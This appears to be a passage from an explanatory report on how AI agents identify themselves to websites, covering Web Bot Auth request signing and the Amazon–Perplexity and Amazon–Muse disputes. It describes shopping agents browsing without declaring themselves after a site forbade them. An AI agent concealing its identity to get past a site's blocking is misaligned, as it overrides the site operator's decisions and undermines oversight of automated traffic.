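The holder can also let an AI agent use the credential. Adler and colleagues regard this as a legitimate use, since a site may accept an assistant more readily if a real person has vouched for it. World's new tools for banks, as of October 2026, also include checks on AI agents, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026). As with PACT, the agent would use up its owner's allowance.

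### Signing an agent's requests

Many bots already identify themselves with a line of text called a user-agent string, which every browser also sends. Anyone can copy that text, so a scraper can claim to be Google's crawler. Some operators also publish lists of their network addresses, but an operator that rents cloud servers often shares its addresses with the cloud provider's other customers.

Web Bot Auth replaces the text with a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

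1. The agent's operator creates a signing key and publishes the matching verification key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request and includes that address. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting, the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The site fetches the verification key, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature.
4. The site applies its own policy. It might let the agent read pages but not buy anything, limit it to 100 requests an hour, or block it.

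The address identifies the agent, so the operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation. A site that has never dealt with the operator can still check the signature on the first visit.

A basic signature that covers only a site's name is valid for any page there until it expires, and Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. Anyone who intercepted such a request could reuse its signature on that site for up to a day. An agent can prevent most such reuse by also signing the particular page and action.

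A valid signature shows only that somebody with the operator's key signed the request. The operator could be dishonest, and an operator with a bad reputation can start again at a new address. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because the system is for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

The signature also doesn't identify the agent's user. An August version of the draft by Meunier and Major forbids tying a key to an individual, which protects privacy. But if one user of a popular agent buys 5,000 tickets through it, the site can tell only that the agent made many purchases. The site can slow down all of the agent's users or none of them, much as with people sharing a Tor address. To treat them separately, it would need something like an account login or a personhood credential.

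Web Bot Auth has powerful supporters. Thibault Meunier works for Cloudflare and Sandor Major for Google. Cloudflare checks the signatures for its customers, OpenAI signs ChatGPT agent's requests, and Google's Fraud Defense also supports signed agents. According to a blog post, *web-bot-auth*, an Amazon employee co-wrote a companion draft for a registry of agents. The standard is late. The same post says the working group meant to submit its specifications by 30 April 2026, but the IETF lists the group's first version of this draft under 1 September.

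Signing is voluntary, so Web Bot Auth does nothing about a scraper that sends unsigned requests and imitates an ordinary browser. People's browsers don't sign either. The August draft by Meunier and Major therefore warns that a site can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, not even whether it is automated. If every honest agent signed, a site would still have to tell people from dishonest bots in the unsigned traffic. But it could be stricter with unsigned visitors that looked automated, since it would no longer risk blocking an honest agent.

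Even honest operators have little reason to sign if sites mostly use the signature to block them.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, have been arguing over whether AI agents should identify themselves. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Ropes & Gray.

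Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its shopping assistant out of Amazon. Weld (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping* that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order that same month.

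On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. The hacking law punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without permission, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports their finding that the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser on the user's own machine makes every request to Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon and that the assistant is only a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals for using an AI browser.

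The Ninth Circuit's ruling is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks the outcome might differ for an agent whose maker's servers contact the website directly. ChatGPT agent, which launched with a browser on OpenAI's servers, could be one such agent. If so, the agents that sites find hardest to detect, those running in their users' own browsers, also have the best protection from hacking law.

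The court didn't decide whether an agent has to declare itself, so Amazon is still free to require it in its terms of service. Breaking such terms can have serious consequences. Ropes & Gray mention hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn. hiQ won its best-known ruling under the same hacking law, but a court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

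MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider its August ruling. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court that relied more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The August ruling depends on the finding that those servers never contact Amazon's directly, so new evidence on that point could change the result.

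Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before, complaining that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Constantin quotes an Amazon spokesperson who compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

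The comparison with delivery apps supports Amazon up to a point. A restaurant has to cook and pack whatever the app's customers order, so it has good reason to want a say in whether the app lists it. But a delivery app lists the restaurant publicly, whereas a shopping agent uses the customer's own account to buy what the customer could have bought by hand. Perplexity argues that such an agent should have the same rights as its user, and compares it to a browser that fills in an address at the checkout. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Amazon earns money from adverts that an agent can ignore, and Perplexity would lose a selling point if the largest shops could block its assistant.

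If the user is the one accessing the site, the user may also be breaking its rules. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy up tickets. He asks whether, on the August reasoning, Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers. Amazon relied on the same idea that September, when it began showing Muse users a message saying that letting an unauthorised agent in violates the conditions they agreed to as customers.
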